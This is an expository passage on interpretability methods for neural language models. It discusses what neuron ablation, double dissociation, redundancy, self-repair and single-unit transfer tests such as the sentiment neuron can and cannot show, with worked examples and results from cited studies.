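Replacing these units with their average values also reduced every score to zero, so they differ from the neuron that always sits near 5. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found an even smaller set in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images. After they masked five neurons, the model produced only end-of-sentence markers, whatever the picture showed.

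Random controls can also be too easy to beat, because a random neuron may barely activate on the test inputs, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter control. The main experiment moved neurons selected for one language to their average values on other languages. The control moved random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the control had only about 1% of the main experiment's effect, and it harmed the target language no more than the others.

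One random group may also be unrepresentative, so it is safer to average over several. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, used ten random groups for each comparison. They ablated neurons whose activity rises with how story-like a text is, then measured the increase in the model's prediction loss on texts that varied in story-likeness. In three models, the correlation between this increase and the text's story-likeness was between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with close to zero for random neurons. Testing a range of texts makes general damage a less likely explanation, because general damage should affect texts of every kind.

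Testing the network on an unrelated task is the most direct check for general damage, but it can mislead if one task is more easily disrupted than the other. Long-distance agreement, for example, might fail before simple agreement in any damaged network. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs task A but not task B, and another impairs B but not A. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results. Units 776 and 988 show a double dissociation, since removing one impairs agreement with plural subjects and removing the other impairs agreement with singular ones.

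Another approach is to compare ablations that do equal damage overall. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends this after finding that its main ablation severely damaged the model's general ability to predict text. It also recommends removing different proportions of the network to see whether a specific deficit appears before general failure.

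### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied double dissociation to 46 tasks spanning language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each test item was a pair of similar prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =".

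Models of this size have well over a million MLP neurons, too many to ablate one by one for every task. Han and colleagues therefore estimated each neuron's effect with attribution patching:

score = (activation on original prompt − activation on alternative prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron would shift the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron gets a high score only if it responds differently to the two prompts and the answer is sensitive to that neuron. For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons, which is about 1,770 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They then ablated these neurons while the model did a different task from either the same area or another one.

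They ran the experiment with three replacement methods on the Qwen model. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same area and then on tasks in other areas.

| Area the neurons came from | Counterfactual: same / other | Mean: same / other | Zero: same / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
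| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

With every method, ablating an area's neurons did more damage within that area than outside it, but the amount of damage varied greatly. Counterfactual ablation of the physical reasoning neurons lowered scores on other physical tasks by 14.9 points, while mean ablation lowered them by only 1.8. The choice of method therefore affects any estimate of how much a model depends on these neurons, but not the conclusion that different areas depend on different neurons.

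Each area's neurons serve as the control for the others. This is a better control than random neurons, because every set is the same size and all the neurons have a strong estimated effect on some task. Between two areas, removing either one's neurons hurts that area more than the other, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the damage. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where some comparisons across the six models were not statistically significant.

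Some of the damage within an area may come from similarities between tasks other than a shared kind of reasoning. For example, the formal tasks include the same sums in digits and in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template. Han and colleagues found that the wording of the prompts only partly explained which tasks shared neurons, but this check did not cover the ablation results.

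They also show the damage in free text, using the Qwen model's answers to a question about how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when its language neurons were set to zero, and it wrote fluently but drew the wrong conclusions when its physical reasoning neurons were set to zero. To make the effect visible in a single answer, the researchers ablated the top 5% of neurons instead of 0.1%. In their accuracy tests with counterfactual ablation, ablating 5% lowered accuracy by 43 points within an area but also by nearly 17 points outside it, so the damage was much less specific.

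### When every programming language fails at once

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) looked for neurons specialised for five programming languages. They scored each neuron by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of its gradient, and counted attention units as well as MLP neurons. They classed a neuron as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. They also identified a "language-agnostic" set of neurons that were highly active for all five.

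The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each score is the percentage of programming problems for which at least one of three attempts passed every test.

| Units set to zero | Python | Go |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 71.3 |
| 9,400 Python-specific units | 43.9 | 68.3 |
| 9,400 random units | 54.9 | 51.8 |
| 6,110 Go-specific units | 71.3 | 4.3 |
| 6,110 random units | 67.1 | 58.0 |
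| 27,086 language-agnostic units | 0 | 0 |
| 27,086 random units | 30.5 | 22.0 |

Python and Go form a double dissociation. The evidence for the Go units is very strong, because removing them almost eliminated the model's ability to write Go, while removing as many random units lowered its Go score by only 13 points. Removing the Python units lowered the Python score by just 11 points more than removing random units did. The model could still write Go almost as well as before, which is better evidence that these units are specific to Python.

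The language-specific sets weren't always this selective. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the Python neurons reduced the Python score from 46.3% to 7.9%, but it also reduced the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%. The selection method also mattered. An older method uses only how often neurons activate for each language, and removing the Python neurons it chose in Llama lowered the Python score only to 42.8%.

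Removing the language-agnostic units, which made up 0.6% of the Qwen model and 0.9% of Llama, reduced the score to zero in every language. Removing a similar set chosen with the older method, 1% of Llama's units, had the same effect. Yin and colleagues conclude that these units encode programming constructs common to all the languages. But their ablation tests covered only programming, and removing the same number of random units also lowered the models' scores by roughly half to three-quarters.

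General damage to the model would explain the result equally well. Yin and colleagues selected units that were highly active for every programming language. Ji and colleagues similarly selected units that were highly active for every kind of prompt, and ablating them destroyed abilities that have nothing to do with code. A researcher could test between the two explanations by removing Yin and colleagues' language-agnostic units and asking the model to continue an ordinary English paragraph. If it still could, the evidence that the units are specific to programming would be much stronger.

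## Why removing a neuron can understate its importance

Ablation measures how well the rest of the network copes without a neuron, which can differ a lot from what the neuron does in normal use. Suppose neurons a and b both equal 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, and a later step computes

output = min(1, a + b)

When the concept is present, the output is 1. If we set a to zero, the output is min(1, 0 + 1), which is still 1, and the same happens if we set b to zero. If we set both to zero, the output falls to 0. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

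Single ablations can also overstate importance. If the later step computes a × b, removing either neuron destroys the output, so the two individual effects add up to twice the effect of removing both. In general, knowing the effect of removing each neuron isn't enough to predict the effect of removing the group.

### Redundancy in real models

Removing unit 776 from Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM, for example, did no harm on easy sentences, where other units also carried the subject's number. Transformers have a lot of redundancy too. Antverg and Belinkov could ablate about 400 of the 768 coordinates in multilingual BERT's word representations with little effect on the output, whichever ranking they used to choose the coordinates.

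*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) compares removing a unit with removing the information it carries. One unit in its language model distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating that unit changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the whole function/content direction from the first layer's output increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. The model used the information, but many units carried it, so ablating one had little effect.

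The effect of removing a single neuron can be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) ablated MLP neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured how much worse the model predicted the text of its own reasoning. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, while rounding error alone could produce a change of about 0.0001. When single neurons were ranked separately on two halves of the data, the rankings barely agreed (correlation 0.06). For groups of 100 neurons, the correlation rose to 0.78.

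Mishra also ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's effect with the sum of its members' individual effects. In 90% of the groups, ablating the whole group made predictions worse, although the individual effects added up to an improvement. Mishra concludes that individual effects cancel out. But a small, consistent rounding error in the individual effects would also add up over 100 neurons, so this result is weaker evidence of cancellation than it seems.

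### Searching for groups

Testing every group of neurons isn't feasible. At 1,000 ablations per second, testing each of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 MLP neurons on its own would take under two minutes. Testing every pair would take about 56 days, and testing every group of three about 5,000 years.

Researchers can save time by ablating large groups first. If removing a group changes nothing, they discard it. Otherwise, they split it in half and test each half. With one influential neuron among 1,024, this takes 21 ablations instead of 1,024. For k influential neurons among N, the number of ablations grows roughly as k log(N/k) + k, provided every group containing an influential neuron shows an effect.

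Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, used this kind of search on models doing arithmetic with numbers below 300. Their "neurons" are coordinates of an MLP's output, not MLP neurons. They ablated coordinates by replacing them with their averages, and kept splitting a group as long as ablating it could plausibly change at least 20% of the answers.

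They also ablated every candidate coordinate individually to check the search. The table shows how many influential coordinates the search found. "Strongest" means ablating the coordinate alone broke at least half of the correct answers in one of the test sets. "Cost" refers to the search for coordinates that break correct answers.

| Model | Cost, compared with testing all | Break correct answers: found | Strongest of these: found | Correct wrong answers: found |
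|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 1.96% | 120 of 160 | 48 of 48 | 11 of 168 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.63% | 38 of 38 | 17 of 17 | 3 of 23 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4.06% | 298 of 398 | 24 of 24 | 10 of 16 |

With a second task included, the search found 129 of the 133 strongest coordinates but only 791 of all 1,198, while doing 2.14% of the work of testing every coordinate. It works well when one coordinate dominates its group. In one layer of Qwen2-7B, the model kept at most 1% of its previously correct answers when 475 coordinates were ablated, and at most 3% when just one of them was. The search works badly when ablating the whole group masks the effects of individual coordinates. For example, ablating one coordinate might correct a wrong answer, but ablating hundreds at once is more likely to damage the calculation further.

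This search doesn't solve the redundancy problem, because it reports only coordinates that matter individually. In the min(1, a + b) example, the group containing both neurons shows an effect, but once the search splits a and b into different halves, neither half does, so it discards both. To find redundant neurons, a researcher would have to stop at the smallest group that still has an effect.

Clustering neurons by the similarity of their activations can help researchers choose which groups to ablate. Since a and b always have the same value, they would fall in the same cluster, and the researcher could then ablate the whole cluster. But clustering would miss a backup neuron that becomes active only after the first one fails.

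Attribution can shorten the list of candidates, but an ordinary gradient also misses redundancy. When a and b are both 1, their sum is well above the limit of 1, so changing a slightly has no effect and its gradient is zero. Sovrano and colleagues averaged the gradient along a path between two sets of activations. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each neuron scores 0.5 and the scores correctly add up to 1.

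Attribution scores remain estimates. In Qwen2-7B, they were highest in late layers, while the ablations with the strongest effects on arithmetic were mostly in early layers. In Qwen2-1.5B, the attribution step kept all 43,008 MLP-output coordinates (1,536 in each of the 28 layers), so the saving there came entirely from ablating groups.

### Are readable neurons more important?

Researchers naturally pay most attention to neurons they can describe. Morcos et al. (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether such neurons matter more in networks that classify images. They measured how readable a unit is by its class selectivity:

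selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy fell when the researchers ablated it, so the clear "dog" units were no more important than the confusing ones.

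Redundancy may explain part of this result. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up by Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed the result when they ablated single units but found signs that selectivity was mildly beneficial when they ablated many together. Selective units may also matter mainly during training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), ablating them did more damage in the first passes through the training data than later. Penalising selectivity from the start made the final network significantly worse, but penalising it only from the fifth pass onwards made little difference.

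The evidence from language models is mixed. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. But in Huang and colleagues' interchange tests, neurons chosen for their descriptions mostly did no better than random neurons.

Two recent studies of grammar selected the units that respond most to syntax and compared them with random units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), replacing the top 1% with an average value lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random units. The gap was clearer in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), where zeroing random attention and MLP units consistently lowered accuracy by less than 1%, much less than zeroing the syntactic units did. These results show that some selective groups matter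 more than random groups, but not that a model's most readable neuron is likely to be important.

### Self-repair

In the min(1, a + b) example, b has the same value whether or not a is present. In real models, later components often change their output after an ablation, so the behaviour partly survives. Researchers call this self-repair.

Wang and colleagues first described this effect in 2022 in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John that Li and Janson later used. When they ablated the attention heads that normally supply "John", other heads contributed more to the answer. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favours networks with backup components.

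In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole layers by replacing their outputs with those the same layers produced on other prompts.

For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the top answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes after the layer is ablated, when later layers can respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller, although we might expect it to be larger because later layers also lose an input they rely on.

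Part of the explanation was that a later attention layer contributed more to the leading answer's logit after the ablation. The other part was that late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less when the ablated attention layer no longer raised it. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads in several model families, on ordinary text. They measured it as

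self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

One cause is the rescaling a transformer applies before computing the logits, when it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges the remainder by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's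 direct effect on average, though they describe the figure as a rough guide.

They also traced some self-repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the head seems less important than it is. In Llama-7B, the most active compensating neuron of the 11,008 in the final layer often offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

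Why models have this property is less clear. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would reward having backups. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer improves a running guess at the next token, so if one head fails to do a job, a later head can do it instead. In support, they note that the "backup" heads in GPT-2 small do the same job as the main heads on other text. But models don't seem to compensate for the loss of some heads with very basic functions, such as attending to the previous token.

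### Ablation as a dose

Deleting a component gives only two measurements, one with it and one without it. These can't distinguish a backup that switches on when the component fails from a part that was responding all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) separated these possibilities by changing a neuron's signal gradually.

They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that were identical except for one fact, which made one statement true and the other false. The models had to answer "True" or "False". For a neuron with activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, the researchers set the value to

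a(λ) = m + λ(a − a′)/2

where m is the midpoint of a and a′. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite answer.

On this scale, ordinary ablation can have opposite effects on a true statement and its false partner. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, a(λ) = 5 + 3λ, so setting the neuron to zero means λ = −1.67, which pushes the activation past its value on the false statement. On the false statement, a(λ) = 5 − 3λ, so setting it to zero means λ = +1.67, which strengthens the neuron's usual signal. This difference could explain some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair.

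The researchers first looked for the neurons that mattered most to the answer, which they call the core. The core was one neuron in Llama 3 8B and two in each of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Moving it to λ = −1 removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the models' total preference for the right answers. This is a counterfactual ablation, and a neutral ablation would probably remove less. The three models they checked in more detail still preferred the right answer on average afterwards, so a test that counted only wrong answers could have missed most of the effect.

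Next, they held the core at various values of λ and measured how much other parts of the network supported the right answer. To measure a part's contribution E, they replaced its value with the one it takes on the partner statement and recorded how far the preference for the right answer fell. A negative E means that the part was working against the right answer. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, most contributions roughly followed a straight line:

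E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant *own* is the part's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the core. Of the 81 downstream directions tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were directions in the outputs of attention heads or MLPs. In 52 cases γ was negative, so the part is a counterweight that opposes the core's signal. The other 16 were relays, which pass the signal on.

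One counterweight is a Gemma neuron associated with the word "wrong". Averaged over true and false statements, its line has own = −0.22 and γ = −0.73, so its contribution is about −0.95 with the core intact, −0.22 with the core neutral and +0.51 with the core reversed. The neuron responds to the core in the same way in all three cases. It works against the core's signal, so it supports the right answer only when the core is reversed. Someone who compared only the intact and reversed values might mistake it for a backup that had switched on to support the right answer.

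Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of existing opposition, not a reaction to damage. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. A backup that switched on at some threshold should have produced a bend. Parts also tended to respond more strongly when their input weights lined up with the core's output vector, so the response seems to reflect the model's wiring.

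The researchers also tested the attention heads from the original GPT-2 name task. Seven of the ten heads that the core could influence followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including several that Wang and colleagues had called backups. The strongest counterweight by far was a head already known to suppress whichever token the model is about to predict.

"Already opposed" means that the part responds negatively to the core; its overall contribution can still be positive. One counterweight in Mistral has own = +0.30 and γ = −0.08, so it supports the right answer by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 when the core is neutral.

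Apart from the GPT-2 test, the study covers only one task, with a single-word answer. The researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so 68 out of 81 isn't an estimate for neurons in general. Beyond λ = −1, most responses level off and the law fails. Even within the range, a slightly curved line fitted the data better, so the results support a smooth, nearly proportional response more strongly than an exactly straight one.

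The result also doesn't replace Rushing and Nanda's explanation based on rescaling. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues checked, but their intervention swaps a signal for its opposite, which may not shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling is still a cause of self-repair after deletion.

### What a null result shows

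If ablating a neuron doesn't change a behaviour, the neuron isn't necessary for that behaviour on the tested inputs, given the rest of the network. This is useful to someone who wants to shrink a model by removing neurons. But the result doesn't show that the neuron is inactive, carries no relevant information or goes unused in the intact model. In the min(1, a + b) example, neuron a supplies half of the sum, yet ablating it doesn't change the output.

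Even this limited conclusion requires a test that could have detected an effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends a continuous measure with room to change, such as a logit difference, and matched controls on data not used to choose the component.

To test whether other components are compensating for an ablated neuron, a researcher can hold later components at their normal values and measure the neuron's direct effect, or ablate the neuron together with its likely backups. If removing neuron a has no effect while its backup b is intact, but destroys the output once b is also removed, then b was compensating for the loss of a.

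## Testing whether one neuron can solve a new task: the sentiment neuron

Ablation measures what a model can do without a neuron, while a transfer test measures how well someone can do a new task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, using only that neuron's value.

In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a unit that could sort film reviews by sentiment almost as accurately as all 4,096 units in its network together. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that a classifier using the same network did almost as well without that unit. Both results can be true because one unit can contain most of the information about sentiment while other units contain it too.

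### How the test works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the language model's weights and run it on each labelled text.
2. Record every unit's activation at a chosen point, such as the end of the text.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from all the activations, with a penalty that favours using few units.
4. Take the unit with the most influence on the prediction, choose a threshold for its value on the training examples, and measure its accuracy on new ones.

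Logistic regression gives text i a probability p_i of being positive:

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ_j w_j x_ij))

Here x_ij is the activation of unit j on text i, w_j is that unit's weight and b is a constant. With y_i = 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones, the training procedure chooses b and the weights to minimise

−Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ Σ_j |w_j|

The first sum measures the prediction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength.

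This gives few non-zero weights because a weight stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the error faster than it increases the penalty. When unit j's weight is zero, moving it away from zero reduces the error at a rate of |Σ_i (y_i − p_i) x_ij| and increases the penalty at a rate of λ. If λ is 10 and the error would fall at a rate of only 8, the weight stays at exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights, by contrast, grows at a rate of zero when the weight is zero, so almost every unit gets at least a small weight.

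The L1 penalty can also give a weight of zero to a unit that would have predicted the labels well by itself. Once another good predictor has a nonzero weight, the remaining errors y_i − p_i shrink, so adding a unit with the same information helps less.

An L1 probe can select one neuron and leave out others that are strongly correlated with it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used L1 probes to find MLP neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 MLP neurons. Their probes selected 22 neurons in total on three datasets. Of these, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the probe had left out.

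### One unit among 4,096

Radford and colleagues trained a single-layer variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read one byte at a time (one character, in ordinary English text) and learned only to predict the next byte, not star ratings or sentiment labels. For the transfer test, they used the tanh of each unit's final cell state, a value between −1 and 1.

A classifier using all the units reached 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. The best earlier system had reached 90.2%. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the L1 classifier needed only 11 labelled examples to match one earlier system and 232 to match the best one, while those systems had each used 6,920.

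The researchers chose the L1 penalty because it worked better with few labels, then noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units and that one of them was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values formed two clearly separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of reviews correctly, nearly as many as the 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

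Radford and colleagues concluded that this one number holds almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains. But the comparison shows only that the other units add little once the classifier has the sentiment unit. Those other units might contain nothing about sentiment or much of the same information.

The researchers also changed the unit's value while the network generated reviews. With the unit fixed at +1, the network produced sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced sentences such as "A waste of time and money." Some of the reviews generated at −1 still contained praise, which may reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one. The researchers published only a small set of random samples and did not report how often the sentiment changed.

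### Weaker results outside reviews

The network's advantage was mostly limited to short reviews. The table compares a classifier using all 4,096 units with the strongest alternative Radford and colleagues listed for each task. For Yelp, the comparison is with a simple classifier based on short word sequences.

| Task | All 4,096 units | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 86.9% | 83.1% |
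| Product reviews (CR) | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Polarity of opinions (MPQA) | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 95.22% | 95.64% |
| Similarity of two sentences (SICK), correlation | 0.792 | 0.868 |

The MPQA result is the most relevant here because that task is also about positive and negative opinions. A unit that predicts the sentiment of reviews may not track sentiment equally well in other kinds of text. But these scores come from the whole network, so they don't measure the unit's performance alone.

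Accuracy on Yelp improved by little more than one percentage point when the number of labelled examples grew 10,000-fold. Radford and colleagues suggest that a network trained on product reviews has learned little about hospitality or atmosphere. They also suspect that the network represents the last few sentences of a long review better than the rest because it processes text byte by byte.

### A classifier without the unit

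Donnelly and Roegiest used the weights Radford and colleagues released and trained classifiers on four sets of reviews. They compared classifiers that used all the units, all except the sentiment unit, and the sentiment unit alone.

| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
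| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points, so the other units must contain nearly all the same information. The unit alone also fell further behind the full set of units on short reviews. It came within 1 point of the full set on IMDB, the dataset for which Radford and colleagues had reported the near-tie, but was about 3 points behind on each of the other datasets, which on SST meant 39% more errors.

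Donnelly and Roegiest overstate their result when they say that the unit seems to hinder the classifier on SST, because the difference of 0.11 points is about one sentence in 900. They also deleted each of the other units in turn, and the best deletion raised accuracy to 92.15%. With 4,096 deletions to choose from, the best one would probably produce a small gain by chance even if no unit were harmful.

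Their own retrained copy of the network and a copy trained by Nvidia both developed a strongly predictive sentiment unit too, so the original wasn't an accident of one training run. In both copies, high values meant negative sentiment, the reverse of the original. This reversal doesn't matter because the sign of an LSTM cell is arbitrary, like that of a gated neuron.

### Why 100 random units can beat the best one

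Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 units chosen at random. Most of them were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone. Only about 24 of the 1,000 sets should have contained the sentiment unit, so its presence can't explain why most of the classifiers did better.

A simplified calculation shows how weak units can do this together. Suppose a unit's values follow a bell curve for positive reviews and another with the same spread for negative reviews, and that the two averages are d standard deviations apart. If n such units vary independently within each class, the best linear classifier has an accuracy of

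Φ(d√n / 2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. To match the sentiment unit's 88.5%, d√n must be about 2.4. With 100 units, d needs to be only 0.24, and a unit that weak is right just 55% of the time by itself. Real units overlap in what they contain, so they would have to be somewhat better than this.

The comparison is between one number and a hundred, so it doesn't show that the sentiment unit is ordinary. Many units predicted sentiment poorly by themselves, although Donnelly and Roegiest found a few that rivalled the sentiment unit. The sentiment unit concentrates information that is also spread thinly over much of the network.

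A similar pattern appears in transformers, where choosing the right neurons matters most when a classifier can use only a few. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) used MLP neurons at the end of a question to predict whether three models would answer it falsely. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With thousands of neurons, random sets did slightly better than selected ones (0.829 against 0.825 in Mistral 7B). With 4 to 256 neurons, selected sets beat random neurons from the same layers in all three models on TriviaQA, one of two question datasets, and the advantage was largest for the smallest sets.

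### How one added word changes the answer

Donnelly and Roegiest also added a single word to the end of each test review. On SST, "Wonderful" cut the accuracy of a classifier using all units from 91.76% to 52.17%, and "Terrible" cut it to 72.16%. One word made little difference on IMDB, where reviews are about ten times as long, but ten copies of a positive word reduced accuracy to 50.30%.

This happened because the researchers read the units only at the end of the text. When they averaged each unit's value over the whole review, accuracy on SST stayed at about 89% with either word. Averaging lowered accuracy on short reviews with no added word from 91.76% to 88.03%, but raised it slightly on IMDB.

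These tests used all the units, so they don't isolate the sentiment unit. Still, the results fit Radford and colleagues' description of it as a running estimate of local sentiment. OpenAI reported that words such as "best" and "horrendous" shifted its value sharply, and that the value often moved again at the end of a phrase or sentence. Its final value may reflect how a review ends more than the reviewer's overall opinion. The ending of an IMDB review usually matches that opinion, which would explain how such a unit can score 92%.

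### Deleting a unit from the classifier or from the model

In what Donnelly and Roegiest call ablation, they removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and trained a new classifier on the remaining units. They never altered the language model itself, so their method tests whether the information exists elsewhere in the network, but not whether the language model needs the neuron.

Suppose units a and b always have the same value, but the rest of the network uses only a. If we delete a from the classifier's inputs, the new classifier uses b and does just as well. If we instead set a to zero inside the model, the rest of the network loses the information. Conversely, if a unit encodes the label but the model doesn't use it, deleting it can ruin the classifier without affecting the model.

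Because the network is recurrent, the sentiment unit's output helps to set the other units' gates at the next byte, so some of the sentiment information in those units may have come from it. Removing the unit from the classifier's inputs doesn't remove that information. A researcher could test whether the other units depend on the sentiment unit for it by holding that unit at its average value from the first byte onwards and training a classifier on the other units' new activations. Measuring how much worse the same intervention makes the model's next-byte predictions could show whether the model needs the unit. Neither paper reports these experiments.

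Fixing the unit at +1 or −1 does change the model itself, and it shows that the unit can influence the sentiment of the output, but not that the unit is the only one that normally controls it. Suppose the tone of the next words depends on 2s + r, where s is the sentiment unit's value and r is the combined contribution of the other units. In a negative review, s might be −0.4 and r might be −1, so the tone is −1.8 and the other units supply more than half of it. If we set s to +1, the tone becomes 2 − 1 = +1, and the review turns positive despite the other units.

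Generation also amplifies the change. The network takes its own output as input, so after a few positive words, the other units respond to positive text as well. These units may therefore cause part of the effect on a whole review.

### Sentiment as a direction in transformers

Later work on transformers has mostly found sentiment in directions rather than in single units. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the sentiment value of a residual-stream vector x is the dot product v · x. Like a single neuron's activation, this is one number per token, but it can depend on every coordinate of x.

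In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used short invented film reviews to look for directions that represent sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In GPT-2 small, five methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. Each direction depended on many coordinates, as the researchers expected in a space without a privileged basis.

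They also tested whether the model uses the direction. They replaced x with

x′ = x − (v · x)v

at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B, which sets the sentiment value to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. They used SST sentences that contained a comma and that the model had originally classified correctly. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. The model itself had to answer, with no new classifier to make up for the loss, so this is much better evidence of use than a classifier's accuracy. But the researchers had found v by training it to change the model's answers, so it may have more effect than a direction that merely predicts the labels.

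Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, although commas have no sentiment. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the model gathers a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation after it. The LSTM's sentiment unit behaved somewhat similarly when it changed value at the end of a sentence.

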